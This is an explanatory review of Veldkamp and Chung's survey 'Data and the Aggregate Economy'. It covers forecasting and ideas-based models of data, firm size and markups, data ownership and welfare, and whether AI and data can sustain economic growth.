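# Veldkamp and Chung's "Data and the Aggregate Economy": how data affect growth, firms, business cycles and welfare

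## The survey and what it means by data

*Data and the Aggregate Economy* is a survey article by the economists Laura Veldkamp and Cindy Chung, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in June 2024. It addresses a gap in macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. Macroeconomists once analysed farming and land use, and later built their models around labour and capital (such as machines and buildings) because production had moved into factories. Much of production now runs on information, but few models include it. Veldkamp and Chung ask how to model it, and what would follow for growth, prices, jobs and the size of firms. To show what is at stake, they point to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, which together made up nearly a fifth of the value of the US stock market at the time of writing. They take that value to reflect the firms' data. This is a little loose, since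 Apple's share price also reflects the phones it sells, but few economists would dispute that data are now a large asset.

The article took five years, starting with a plenary talk that Veldkamp, a professor at Columbia Business School, gave under the same title at the Society for Economic Dynamics' 2019 annual meeting in St Louis. Veldkamp's slides (2019) presented a single model, in which data are information that helps a firm forecast, for example, what its customers will want. By October of that year Chung, then at the University of Chicago and now an assistant professor of finance at the University of Miami, had joined as co-author. Veldkamp and Chung's draft (2019) added a second model, in which data work like ideas and can raise a firm's productivity without limit. The published article adds a third view, in which data are a raw material that skilled workers turn into usable knowledge.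 That view draws on Veldkamp's research with the economist Simona Abis, which Veldkamp had described in a newsletter essay, *Laura Veldkamp on Modeling and Measuring the Data Economy* (2020), as a study of the "industrialization of knowledge production". A textbook, Baley and Veldkamp's *The Data Economy* (2025), is a longer successor to the survey.

### What counts as data

Veldkamp and Chung define data as any information that a computer can store as a string of zeroes and ones. This includes songs, poems, patents, scientific breakthroughs and ideas about how to run a warehouse, but they set these aside because firms in the big data boom have mostly collected records of what people do. Such records show who bought what online, which links they clicked, what they wrote in reviews, and how busy the roads near a shop look from a satellite. Firms use them to forecast sales and earnings. The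 article focuses on data that firms get as a by-product of ordinary business, rather than on government tax, census and customs records or data from the controlled experiments that some firms run to find out what causes what.

Veldkamp has kept close to this definition since. In the 2023 article *Valuing Data as an Asset*, Veldkamp again begins with digitized information and narrows it to big datasets for prediction, and Baley and Veldkamp include prediction in the definition itself. If data are, by definition, things that improve predictions, it is easy to conclude that their benefits run out, since a prediction can only get so good. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti define data differently in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), the source of the survey's model of data as ideas. For them, an idea is a set of instructions for making something, and data are all other information.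 The CGO, a US research centre, quotes their short version in *Is data nonrivalrous*: "An idea is a production function whereas data is a factor of production." Data in this sense can help produce new ideas as well as forecasts, so the definition alone doesn't imply a limit to their benefits.

Leaving out songs and poems also dates the survey somewhat. Lavan Mahadeva (2025), reviewing *The Data Economy*, points out that computers can now exploit images and sounds at scale, as well as tables of numbers. Developers train generative AI models largely on text, pictures and recordings, and a definition centred on sales records covers little of this material.

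Veldkamp and Chung distinguish data from data technology, the tools that process data, which include machine learning and AI. They define a technology as an innovation that lets a firm make more from the same inputs. Data power the technology, but the two can improve at different times. In a study cited in the survey, Patrick Bajari and colleagues found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved over the years even after they allowed for the number of products and the length of each product's sales history. This suggests that the company's models improved too, beyond whatever the additional data contributed. Businesses have long kept customer records, and Veldkamp and Chung attribute the recent excitement about data to cheaper computing and storage and, most of all, to progress in machine learning.

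### Some economic terms

Productivity is how much valuable output a firm gets from given amounts of labour and capital. If a shoe factory learns that its customers want blue shoes this year and makes them, it earns more from the same machines and staff. A thing is non-rival if many firms can use it at once without using it up. Jones and Tonetti give the example of a person's location history, which any number of firms can analyse at the same time, whereas a delivery van can be in only one place.

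Diminishing returns set in when each extra unit of an input adds less than the one before. In Veldkamp's example, once millions of data points predict something precisely, another million help very little. With increasing returns, each extra unit adds more than the last. A young firm may have increasing returns to data because its first customers' records improve the product, which attracts more customers, so records arrive faster. Economists call this a data feedback loop.

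Veldkamp and Chung also discuss increasing returns to scale, which concern all inputs growing together and arise here because data are non-rival. If a firm doubles its staff and the new employees use its existing customer records, output doubles with no new data. If the firm also doubles its records, and the extra records are of any use, output more than doubles. Data can therefore have diminishing returns on their own and still favour large firms.

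Precision measures how accurate a forecast is. It is one divided by the variance of the forecast error, and the variance is the average squared miss. A shop that typically misjudges weekly demand by 10 pairs of shoes has a variance of 100 and a precision of 0.01. If better data cut the typical miss to 5 pairs, the variance falls to 25 and precision rises to 0.04.

### Data beside ideas, patents and skills

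Growth economists already have well-developed models of technology, so Veldkamp and Chung ask how much of that work carries over to data. Some of it does, because data and technology both raise productivity and are non-rival.

But firms acquire technology and data differently. Developing a new technology takes skilled staff, perhaps a laboratory, prototypes, and often repeated failures. Firms get data when they make a sale. A shop that sells a pair of shoes learns how the customer paid and something about who the customer is, even if it didn't set out to. Veldkamp and Chung accept that collecting and processing data can cost money, but they argue that firms need no extra reward for producing them. Mahadeva has a different emphasis, calling data a manufactured input shaped by incentives. Veldkamp's own work gives this view some support. In *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (2019), Veldkamp, Farboodi,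 Mihet and Thomas Philippon model firms that invest more than they otherwise would because extra production generates extra data. So although "by-product" fairly describes where data come from, firms may still consider the value of the data when they decide how much to produce.

Workers also take ideas with them when they leave a firm. Garment workers in Bangladesh used what they had learned in one factory to start their own firms, and engineers in Silicon Valley carry know-how from one employer to the next. Veldkamp and Chung argue that data are too extensive and complex for anyone to carry in their head, so a worker who wants to take them has to steal them, which is a crime. This also distinguishes data from human capital, the skills that belong to the worker, and from learning by doing, where people come to understand a process by working at it. The argument depends on the law and on the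 size of the data, because copying a file is easy. It is presumably weaker for something small and valuable, such as a client list.

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates found that US business dynamism, the process by which firms start, grow, shrink and close, has declined mainly because knowledge spreads more slowly from the largest firms to the smallest. Veldkamp and Chung suggest that the growth of data could explain this slowdown, since data may spread less readily than older kinds of know-how, but they do not test the suggestion.

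Patents give inventors exclusive rights to an idea for a time. Data have no equivalent, although trade secret law covers some datasets. Veldkamp and Chung wrote in their 2019 draft that a similar institution for data "is probably not needed", because data do not easily leak and firms produce them anyway. They give the same reasons in the 2024 article but weaken the claim to "perhaps".

Data are also easier to sell than inventions. An inventor who explains an invention to a potential buyer gives much of it away. The owner of a dataset can tell a buyer how many users it covers, from which websites and with how much revenue, without revealing what the records show. The owner can sell any number of the records, or make money without handing over any data. For example, an advertising platform can charge for showing an advert to a particular type of user and keep the data it used to select those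 users.

### Why both kinds of model restrict competition

The comparison leads to an odd result about market power, a firm's ability to influence the prices it faces. Since a 1990 paper by Paul Romer, growth economists have held that people invest in new ideas only if they expect market power to bring them some monopoly profit. If rivals could copy an invention at once, competition would push its price down to the cost of making one more copy, and the inventor would never recover the cost of the research.

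Firms that get data from their sales need no such prize, but data models have a different problem, which is that firms may want to sell too much data. Suppose each firm can sell copies of its data while keeping the data itself, and is too small to affect any price. At any price above zero, every firm will then want to sell an unlimited amount, so the model has no equilibrium, meaning no price at which supply matches demand. Veldkamp and Chung conclude that data models also require market power, in this case to create costs for the seller that limit sharing.

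That claim is slightly stronger than their examples support. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms that share a lot of data are more likely to go out of business, which does describe a loss to competitors. In the forecasting model, firms take the price of their goods as given, and sharing has a downside because the model simply assumes that a firm loses some of the data it sells. The mathematics requires some downside to sharing, and market power is one way to get it. The argument is also about what a model must contain to give definite predictions, so it is not evidence that real data markets work better with monopolies.

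### Tools from two other literatures

Some tools for modelling data already existed in research on information frictions, which studies how people act when they know only part of what matters to them. One branch, rational inattention, dates to work by Christopher Sims in 2003 and assumes that people can absorb only a limited amount of information, so they choose what to attend to. These models limit mutual information, a measure from computer science that approximates the number of zeroes and ones needed to transmit a message. Economists have mostly applied the models to human minds, but Veldkamp and Chung propose using the same equations to describe how firms choose which data to process. Existing results then carry over, such as the finding that firms that divide their processing power optimally among different kinds of shock set prices that respond realistically to changes in monetary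 policy. In several older models in this literature, including one that Veldkamp published in 2005, production even generates information as a by-product, but that information is about the state of the whole economy, not a firm's particular customers.

The other literature concerns intangible capital, meaning assets such as brands and know-how that a firm owns but cannot touch. Researchers there generally value an asset by what the firm spent to create it, so data that cost next to nothing to create often count as worth nothing. Accounting rules leave the value of some data open, because a firm records data it bought at the market price but has some discretion over the value of data it produced itself. The models in this literature often treat data much like machinery, with diminishing returns. Veldkamp and Chung find the literature useful mainly for measurement. Spending on information technology,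 for example, is easier to measure than data and gives some idea of how much a firm is investing in such assets.

### The case for theory

Veldkamp and Chung give two reasons for using structural models instead of relying only on past figures. First, the economy is in transition, and extending past trends assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is least safe at such a time. Farm statistics, for example, would have been a poor guide to an industrial economy. Second, governments are considering rules on data in trade and in competition between firms, and there are no observations of the effects of untried rules. A small trial might mislead because it would miss the changes in prices and behaviour that a rule would cause across the economy. A structural model specifies what firms and customers are trying to achieve and how they respond to one another. An economist can estimate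 it from present conditions, change the rule in the model, and work out what everyone would then do.

A structural model fails if its assumptions about behaviour are wrong, just as an extrapolation fails if the future departs from the past. Those assumptions matter a great deal when modelling data. The forecasting model puts a ceiling on what data can add to productivity and the ideas model does not, so they imply different conclusions about whether data can keep an economy growing, even before either is fitted to evidence.

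## Data as information for forecasting, and why its benefits are limited

The forecasting model comes from Veldkamp's work with Maryam Farboodi, an economist at MIT. Veldkamp and Chung simplify a 2022 draft, and the latest version is in *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026). In both, a firm uses data only to predict, and better predictions help it make more valuable goods.

### How the model works

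A shoe company has to decide what to make each season without knowing which choice would suit its customers best. Farboodi and Veldkamp call the best choice the optimal technique, and it could equally be the best way to hold stock or route deliveries. It is the sum of two parts. One part, θ, keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from a long-run average each period and then moves by a random amount. Tastes in shoes behave roughly like this, so last season's sales are some guide to this season's. The other part is a new shock each period, such as freak weather, which no amount of data can predict.

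The quality of the company's goods, meaning their value to customers rather than their workmanship, depends on how far the company's choice is from the best one. In the simplest version, quality equals Ā minus the square of that distance, where Ā is the quality the company would reach with a perfect choice. Missing by two therefore lowers quality four times as much as missing by one.

The company learns about θ by selling things. The number of data points it gets equals its output multiplied by z, which measures how good it is at collecting data. A simple phone app that harvests its users' records has a high z, while a market stall that tracks nothing has a z of zero. Each data point equals θ plus random noise.

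The company does best by choosing its best estimate of θ. Ω, its stock of knowledge, is the precision of that estimate. Because the model's shocks all follow a bell curve, Bayes' law, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, adds the precision of each new data point to Ω. If the noise in a sales record has a variance of 4, the record has a precision of 0.25, and four such records raise Ω by 1.

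On average, the squared miss is the forecast variance, 1/Ω, plus the variance of the unpredictable shock, σ². Expected quality is therefore:

Ā − 1/Ω − σ²

With Ā = 10 and σ² = 1, and the sales records just described, the figures are as follows.

| Stock of knowledge (Ω) | Forecast variance (1/Ω) | Expected quality | Extra records since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 4 |
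| 4 | 0.25 | 8.75 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 8.99 | 384 |

The first 4 extra records add 0.5 to quality, and the last 384 add 0.24. Even unlimited data would not raise quality above 9, because the shock always lowers quality by 1 on average. The table's quality figures are also too high because they leave out drift. As tastes change, old records become less relevant, and the company needs new ones just to keep Ω constant.

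The shock also prevents the company from working out θ exactly from its revenue at the end of each period. If the company could do that, its older records would be worthless.

### Why better forecasts cannot sustain growth

The ceiling of 9 follows from the formula, so a different formula might remove it. In the 2026 version, Farboodi and Veldkamp consider a more general link between forecasts and quality. They find that data used only for prediction could sustain growth forever only if perfect forecasts made infinite output possible and everything that matters for productivity were predictable from data that someone could observe today. Any real randomness would keep firms short of a perfect forecast.

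They reject both conditions. A society that knew tomorrow's conditions could at most produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, and that amount is finite. A shoe company that knows exactly what next year's customers want still has a limited number of machines. Most economic theories also include some random events that nobody can foresee. Growth needs both conditions, so rejecting either one is enough to rule it out. Non-rivalry doesn't remove the limit, because sharing makes data more abundant, and even infinite data would bring only a finite gain.

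This argument is persuasive for prediction, but the claim about finite output depends on the model's assumption that all other technology is fixed. If firms used their forecasts to invent better machines, tomorrow's possible output would no longer be a fixed amount to bring forward. Farboodi and Veldkamp accept this, and show that data can sustain growth if firms use them in research. They also acknowledge that "some of our predictions are unsurprising, given the model assumptions".

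The limit on data's benefits matters more the closer firms are to it. Farboodi and Veldkamp fitted the model to US figures and estimated that infinite data would have raised GDP by almost 30% in 2003, but by only 12% in 2018. With no data, GDP would have been 12% lower in 2003 and 22% lower in 2018. Firms had therefore captured less than a third of the possible gain in 2003 and nearly two-thirds by 2018. The remaining 12% equals about six years of growth at 2% a year, but it would come only once. The estimates are rough because they depend on the model's assumptions about how forecast errors affect output.

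### What Amazon's forecasts show

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) tested for diminishing returns more directly in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*. They used Amazon's retail sales data to see how forecast accuracy varied with the number of products and with how long each product had been on sale. Statistical theory predicts diminishing returns to both. For example, the part of the error that comes from a short sales history should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of its length, so a history four times as long should halve it. Equivalently, precision rises in proportion to the number of periods, as Bayes' law implies when nothing drifts.

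Accuracy did improve with time on sale. Adding products made essentially no difference.

Farboodi and Veldkamp fairly cite the study as evidence of diminishing returns, but its result for products fits poorly with the idea that bigger firms forecast better because they have more data. A retailer that expands its range collects many more records, but at Amazon those records did little to improve forecasts for any one product. Umbrella sales probably don't help much in predicting demand for novels. The simplified model can't capture this because a firm in it has only one thing to predict. The 2026 version adds an extension in which goods have many attributes and a firm learns most about the attributes its own goods emphasise, which seems closer to Amazon's experience. The study covers only one company, however, and measured forecast accuracy rather than profit.

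### Slow starts and early losses

Although each increase in precision is worth less than the last, a small firm can have increasing returns to data because of the data feedback loop. In this model, better goods earn more per unit, which gives the firm a reason to produce more. Farboodi and Veldkamp study the loop by following a single new firm entering an industry where every other firm has already reached its long-run size.

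A new firm's knowledge grows slowly at first because the firm sells little and so records little data. Growth speeds up as sales and records build on each other, then slows as quality approaches its ceiling and the firm loses old knowledge about as fast as it gains new. Plotted over time, the firm's knowledge follows an S-shape. The firm can shorten the slow early stage by buying data from others.

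New firms may have to lose money before they can make a profit. Suppose a new shoe company knows so little that its forecast variance is 16. With the numbers used above, its expected quality is 10 − 16 − 1, or −7, so its shoes have negative value on average. It may still choose to make them, because each sale brings records that will improve later shoes. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that a firm whose expected quality starts below zero can't make a profit without first making a loss. They compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became profitable. The comparison is loose, because Amazon also had to build warehouses and win customers, and a company can lose money on those without learning anything.

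Some firms might never get through this stage. A firm with little data makes poor goods and earns little profit, so it produces little and collects little new data. Farboodi and Veldkamp therefore expect many small firms to stay stuck, others to grow large, and few to remain mid-sized for long. They suggest that a government could help by sharing its data with small firms, as China does with some of them.

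All this holds only for some parameter values. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that growth is S-shaped if:

- returns to capital diminish fast enough (in their notation, α is below one half)
- the cost of building up data is low enough
- demand for the goods is strong enough
- the value of extra knowledge does not fall off too quickly.

In the version of the model fitted to the US economy, α is 0.4, so the requirement on capital holds. The other requirements are harder to check. When data could resolve a great deal of uncertainty, diminishing returns can outweigh the feedback loop from the start, so that there is no slow stage.

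It also disappears in their simulation of a whole economy of similar firms growing together. Good products are scarce at first, so prices are high, which encourages every firm to produce and collect data. A firm that enters alone faces lower prices because its established rivals have already pushed them down. The increasing returns are therefore a problem for new firms in mature industries, and are not a reason to expect growth in the whole economy to accelerate.

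### Have data made large firms larger?

US employment has shifted towards large, old firms. Veldkamp and Chung, citing Steven Davis and John Haltiwanger, report that over 30 years the share of workers at firms under five years old fell from 13% to below 8%. The share at firms with more than 1,000 employees rose from 25% to 33%, while the share at firms with fewer than 100 fell from 40% to 35%. The top 5% of firms by revenue increased their share of revenue from 57% to 67%.

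These changes are in the direction the feedback loop would predict. The figures also imply that the share of employment at mid-sized firms, those with 100 to 1,000 employees, fell from about 35% to 32%, a modest decline that fits the idea of a thinning middle. But the share at young firms would also fall if people started fewer companies, whether or not those companies were short of data. The 30 years also began around 1990, well before cheap storage and modern machine learning, so data could have strengthened the trend later but are unlikely to have started it.

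Evidence from inside firms is more informative. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026), in *The Macroeconomics of Data*, compared the revenue forecasts that managers of listed US firms published between 2002 and 2022 with the firms' actual revenues. Forecasts became 24–41% more accurate, depending on the measure. Larger firms forecast better throughout, but the gains from size diminished sharply. Compared with the largest fifth of firms, the squared error was higher by about 2.1 times the sample average in the smallest fifth, 0.7 times in the next, then 0.3 and 0.2. There is no sign of the slow start that an S-shape implies, but this is a weak test because even the smallest listed firms are usually well past the start-up stage.

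Changes in firm size account for about 80% of the improvement in accuracy. Asriyan and Kohlhas warn against reading this as cause and effect, because size and accuracy probably influence each other. They also find that a firm's forecasts improve after it makes a large acquisition, and take this as support for increasing returns to information. Another possible explanation is that the combined business has steadier revenue than either had alone, which would make forecasting easier without any new information.

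In their own model, which has no feedback loop, firms pay a fixed cost for better information. Only firms with enough sales find it worthwhile, so large firms forecast better even if their customers' records play no part. One of their findings seems to favour this explanation. In a survey of chief financial officers, those at larger firms also made better forecasts of the wider economy. A team of analysts would help with that, but a company's own sales records probably wouldn't help much.

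Asriyan and Kohlhas estimate that better data processing raised productivity across the economy by 3.8–4.4% over the two decades, or around 0.2% a year. *The macroeconomics of data* (Asriyan and Kohlhas, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, put the gain at 5.3–6.7%, so the estimate is sensitive to how they set up the model. It also measures the effect of better data technology, not the return to collecting more data with a firm's existing technology. It is not independent of Farboodi and Veldkamp's estimates for GDP, because both rely on the same source for managers' forecasts.

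Older studies that Veldkamp and Chung review reach different conclusions about which firms gain most. Erik Brynjolfsson and Kristina McElheran found that larger, older plants were quicker to base decisions on data. But smaller firms that adopted the practice later also did better than similar firms that had not, and the advantage from adopting shrank over time. Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt found that spending on information technology brought much lower returns in mid-sized firms than in the Fortune 500.

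### Other explanations

In a 2023 paper that the survey discusses, Philippe Aghion and colleagues emphasise managers' span of control, meaning how much business one firm can run well. They argue that the information technology of the 1990s let the most productive firms expand profitably, at the expense of smaller rivals and workers' share of income. This explanation fits the timing better than one based on customer data. A chain that can run 500 shops from one head office has an advantage even if it never studies its customers.

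Data might also help large firms through the stock market. Juliane Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that investors learn more about large firms because they have longer histories and more activity to analyse. Better forecasts of a firm's value make its shares less risky, so it can raise money more cheaply and grow. A large firm could benefit from investors' data in this way even if it used its own records no better than its rivals do.

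Akcigit and Ates offer another explanation, that knowledge spreads more slowly from large firms to small ones. Veldkamp and Chung suggest that data may be partly responsible for this slowdown. But even without any feedback loop, small firms could fall behind because they can't copy what the leaders know.

These explanations are compatible, and each predicts that large firms will grow relative to small ones, so the employment figures can't distinguish between them. A direct comparison would require knowing how much data each firm holds and uses. Asriyan and Kohlhas note that the US has no direct measure even of firms' total spending on data, so they had to use estimates of spending on hardware, software and cloud computing. Farboodi and Veldkamp leave the size of the effect on firms to future research. Comparing firms with similar sales but different access to their customers' records, perhaps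 after a change in privacy rules, would help. The feedback loop predicts that firms with less access will grow more slowly, whereas cheaper management of large organisations would help both groups equally.

Markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, raise a similar difficulty. Average markups have risen as large, highly productive firms have come to dominate many industries, but this doesn't necessarily mean that data have given these firms more market power. The forecasting model can't be used to test this, since every firm in it takes the price of its goods as given. Jan Eeckhout and Veldkamp, who built a different model for the purpose, point out in *Data and Markups* that markups also reflect lower costs and compensation for risk, both of which data can change.

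It also matters whether markups are measured by product or by firm. Suppose a firm sells plain shoes at a 10% markup and fashionable ones at 50%. If the firm learns from data that more customers want the fashionable pair and shifts production towards it, its average markup rises, although neither product's markup has changed. Eeckhout and Veldkamp, in *Data and Market Power*, an earlier version of this work, argue that a gap between product-level and firm-level trends can be a sign of such switching. A rising average may therefore mean that a firm is making more of what people want, as well as or instead of using market power to charge them more.

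## Data as a source of ideas, and whether AI can sustain growth

In the forecasting model, data help a firm predict what its customers want, and the benefit is limited. Jones and Tonetti treat data as an input to new ideas, with no limit on how much they can add to productivity. In one of their main examples, a carmaker records how people drive and uses the records to train software for self-driving cars. The software is an idea in their sense, and the driving records are an input to it. With a few records the software might manage emergency braking, and with many more it might handle heavy traffic. Once trained, the same software can run in any number of cars.

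A firm's output in this model is:

Ω^η × labour

Productivity here is Ω^η, where Ω is the amount of data the firm uses, rather than the precision of its forecasts, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much data matter.

| Data used (Ω) | Productivity if η = 0.5 | Productivity if η = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2.29 |

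Each extra record still adds less than the one before, but the total never stops rising. An η of 0.5 makes this easy to see, but it is far too high for Jones and Tonetti's model, where it would give larger firms such an advantage that firms would grow without limit. Their other assumptions require η to be below 0.25, and they choose 0.06, which corresponds to a guess that data account for about 5% of GDP. At that value, a firm needs around 100,000 times as much data to double its productivity.

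They also looked at image-recognition experiments at Google and Facebook. On average, doubling the number of training pictures cut the error rate by about 6%, and in the Google experiments the improvement showed no sign of tailing off at 300 million pictures. This is consistent with the forecasting model, in which errors also keep falling towards zero. The models differ over how much a smaller error is worth. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, productivity is a fixed maximum minus the error, so halving an already small error hardly matters. If productivity is instead one divided by the error rate, halving the error rate always doubles productivity. Jones and Tonetti mention this possibility but accept that it need not hold. It seems doubtful for a driverless taxi, since cutting crashes from two per million trips to one is well worth doing but hardly doubles the value of a trip.

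Farboodi and Veldkamp object that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out prediction, and so misses the tension between increasing and diminishing returns. Jones and Tonetti said in a 2020 presentation that they had left out better-informed decisions on purpose. They also suspect that their main results about sharing data would still hold if there were a ceiling on the gains from data.

Even without a ceiling, data alone can't keep the economy growing in this model. More data raise output and more output brings more data, but each round adds less than the last. With η at 0.06, a 10% gain in output from some other source becomes about 10.7%. Growth continues only if something else keeps rising, which in the model is the population. More people buy more goods, start more firms and generate more records. If the population stopped growing, consumption per person would eventually stop growing too.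 Veldkamp and Chung conclude that equating data with productivity makes data "a source of increasing returns and perpetual growth", which overstates what this model shows.

### Who should own the data

Sharing data raises the growth rate. In this model, a larger population has more firms, but not larger ones. A firm that learns only from its own customers therefore gains no data as the population grows, but if firms share data, each can learn from every firm's customers, so its data grow with the whole economy.

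Firms have a reason not to share data, because a rival that has a firm's data is more likely to displace it. In the numerical example, a firm that sold all its data would last five years on average. Its owners would lose their business, but society would lose little, because whoever took over could make the same product. Firms therefore hoard data that would be more useful if many firms had it. They also use all their own customers' data, whatever those customers think about privacy.

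If consumers owned the data, they could sell the same driving records to both Tesla and Waymo. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti accept that Tesla would then charge more for its cars, but note that drivers could offset this by selling their data to several companies. Consumers would still sell slightly too little data, because firms' market power keeps its price low. Jones and Tonetti's 2019 working paper compares these arrangements with the best possible one.

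| Arrangement | Share of its own customers' data a firm uses | Share that other firms use | Long-run growth per year | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 56% | 56% | 0.79% | 100% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 0.79% | 99.5% |
| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 0.79% | 92.5% |
| Government bans data sales | 100% | 0% | 0.67% | 39.6% |

A welfare figure of 92.5% means that people are as well off as they would be under the best arrangement with 7.5% less to consume. To account for privacy, Jones and Tonetti assume that sharing all of a person's data with every firm is as bad for that person as losing 10% of their consumption. Consumer ownership led to higher welfare for most of the values they tried, and where firm ownership did better, the difference was less than 1%. The American Economic Association (2020) reported a similar pattern in the published article, where firms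 sell competitors only a quarter of the data that consumers would.

Jones and Tonetti present these figures as illustrations, and the figures depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that consumers cannot promise to sell their data to only one firm. If they could, Tesla would pay its drivers for exclusive access, and rivals would see no more of the data than when Tesla owned them. Consumer ownership would therefore help only if something, perhaps a ban on exclusive contracts, prevented such deals.

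The other assumption is that every firm's data are equally useful to every other firm. The CGO objects that data often lose much of their value outside the firm that collected them. Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg asked engineers and executives what they could build with exported Facebook data, and concluded that the data were too tailored to Facebook to be much use elsewhere. When Caesars Entertainment went bankrupt, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but an ombudsman expected it to be hard to sell because another company would struggle to absorb it. Amazon's experience also supports this objection, since adding products did little to improve its forecasts.

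The CGO goes too far in claiming that the model breaks down if firms can't learn from one another. Jones and Tonetti solve that case when they consider banning data sales. But the objection casts doubt on the size of the loss from a ban. Their example has roughly 95,000 firms, and a ban halves consumption by cutting each firm off from the records of all the others. If only a few dozen firms had records useful to others, the loss would be much smaller. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the model may suit a single industry, such as radiology, better than a whole economy.

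### Data and the people who analyse them

Both models skip a step, because records are of no use until somebody cleans, stores and analyses them. The survey's third approach, which puts these workers into the model, comes from Abis and Veldkamp (2021), in *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production*. Data managers turn raw records into structured data, and analysts use the structured data to produce knowledge:

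Knowledge = A × data^α × labour^(1−α)

A is the productivity of the technology. The closer the exponent α is to 1, the more slowly the returns to data diminish, and the more an extra record is worth to a firm that already has many. Abis and Veldkamp estimate α separately for analysts who use machine learning and those who use older statistical methods.

They can't observe how much data a firm holds or how much knowledge it produces, so they use job adverts and wages in investment management. How many data managers a firm hires indicates how much data it is adding. The skills listed in its adverts for analysts show which methods it uses. They use wages to calculate the share of revenue that goes to workers, which equals labour's exponent, 1 − α, in this kind of formula.

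The exponent on data is 0.05 higher for machine learning. Abis and Veldkamp describe this as a predicted 5% fall in labour's share of income from knowledge work. The exponents are shares of income, so the fall must be 5 percentage points. If workers received 70% under the old methods, for example, they would receive 65% under the new ones, about 7% less. The owners of data would gain those 5 points. The shift in the exponent is similar in size to the lower end of historians' estimates for the industrial revolution.

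A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. By the end of 2018, about one in seven financial analysts had AI or big-data skills, but the industry had grown so much that the number of jobs using older methods had not fallen.

Investment management may be a poor guide to other industries. It adopted the new methods early and produces almost nothing but knowledge, and research that Abis and Veldkamp cite ranks finance as the industry where AI has the most potential to replace labour. The 5-point fall in labour's share could well be smaller elsewhere. It also applies only to income from knowledge work, so it doesn't imply an equal fall across the whole economy. The job adverts date from before AI systems could write much of the analysis.

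### Do data replace workers?

In that formula, more data make each analyst more productive, and a firm with no analysts produces no knowledge. Veldkamp and Chung suggest that economists could also try a version in which data and labour add together instead of multiplying. Firms would use data to train AI to do work that people did before, so a firm with enough data could manage without staff.

Veldkamp and Chung don't choose between the two versions. They think forecasting with customer records does not obviously displace workers, though it may reduce demand for managers with outdated skills, and a shortage of people with data skills could limit the benefits. They cite Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that AI reduces demand for labour in the tasks it takes over, but that higher productivity increases demand for labour in the remaining tasks.

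Data could also help workers and employers find each other. In a model that the survey discusses, Paolo Martellini and Guido Menzio show that this can improve matches without reducing unemployment, because both sides become choosier when they have more options. Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that people who supply data in exchange for free services are doing work, and that companies should pay them for it, perhaps after bargaining with a union of data suppliers.

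Growth also depends on whether AI can replace workers. Tasks that still need people, if there are any, can limit economic growth however good AI becomes at everything else.

### Could AI keep an economy growing?

In 2021 William Nordhaus asked whether computing and AI were bringing the economy close to a singularity, meaning growth that keeps accelerating. In his model, as Veldkamp and Chung present it, output is:

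(A × K)^α × L^(1−α)

K is information capital, which they suggest one might call data, A is the technology that makes it more productive, and L is labour. Doubling A × K raises output by 23% if α is 0.3 and by 87% if α is 0.9. Growth could accelerate if information replaces other inputs so readily that α keeps rising, while workers receive an ever smaller share of income. Nordhaus used seven measures of how easily information substitutes for conventional inputs, and concluded that a singularity was not near because several non-routine tasks remained bottlenecks. His tests concern the economy rather than the abilities of AI, so an impressive new system doesn't by itself overturn their results. But the tests are now five years old, and the results could change as AI takes on more of the bottleneck tasks.

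Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain why bottlenecks have such a strong effect. As an industry automates, its share of GDP declines, and the parts of the economy that are hard to improve matter more. For example, if a drug company spends half its time designing drugs and half testing them, AI that eliminated the design time would only double the number of drugs it could produce. Aghion and his co-authors use this mechanism to explain why growth stayed fairly steady over the past century despite continual automation.

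They also note that growth could continue without a growing population if AI can do the research that produces new ideas. In theory, this could lead to infinite income in a finite time, unless some essential task proved too hard to improve. But AI might discourage research if inventors feared that others would use it to copy their inventions.

In a 2021 model by Lin William Cong, Danxia Xie and Longtian Zhang, firms use data in research to create new products. Each new product adds less than the one before, so an extra data record adds less in an economy with a large stock of knowledge. But the products last, so data continue to contribute to growth.

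Farboodi and Veldkamp change one assumption in their main model to show that data used for research can sustain growth. In the main model, a better forecast raises the quality of this period's goods, while in the research version it raises the amount by which goods improve on last period's. With the shoe company's numbers from earlier, quality can never exceed 9 in the main model, but it can rise by about 9 every period in the research version. Forecasts still can't become better than perfect, but this now limits only how fast quality improves. If quality rises by the same amount each period, its percentage growth still slows, since 9 is 10% of 90 but only 1% of 900. Growth could be exponential if each increase were proportional to existing quality.

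Most of the growth in this example comes from the assumption that improvements build on one another. With a stock of knowledge of only 1, the shoe company would improve by about 8 a period, and unlimited data would add only 1 more. Data matter more where forecasts without them are so poor that research isn't worth attempting. Farboodi and Veldkamp also say the result depends on whether transaction data are useful for discovering new technologies, and they recommend measuring data used for research separately from other data.

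### Prediction and invention

Veldkamp and Chung call it "likely" that AI will allow data to create new ideas that sustain growth. In their conclusion, however, they describe machine learning and AI as "prediction algorithms, not invention algorithms", and infer that the benefits of data are limited.

AI systems have since produced proofs of mathematical results that nobody had proved before. A proof is a new idea, and it doesn't forecast anything. Veldkamp and Chung infer what AI can produce from how it works, but a system that is good at predicting which step will succeed can combine many such steps into something new. They come close to saying this when they describe AI speeding up drug research by predicting which directions are promising.

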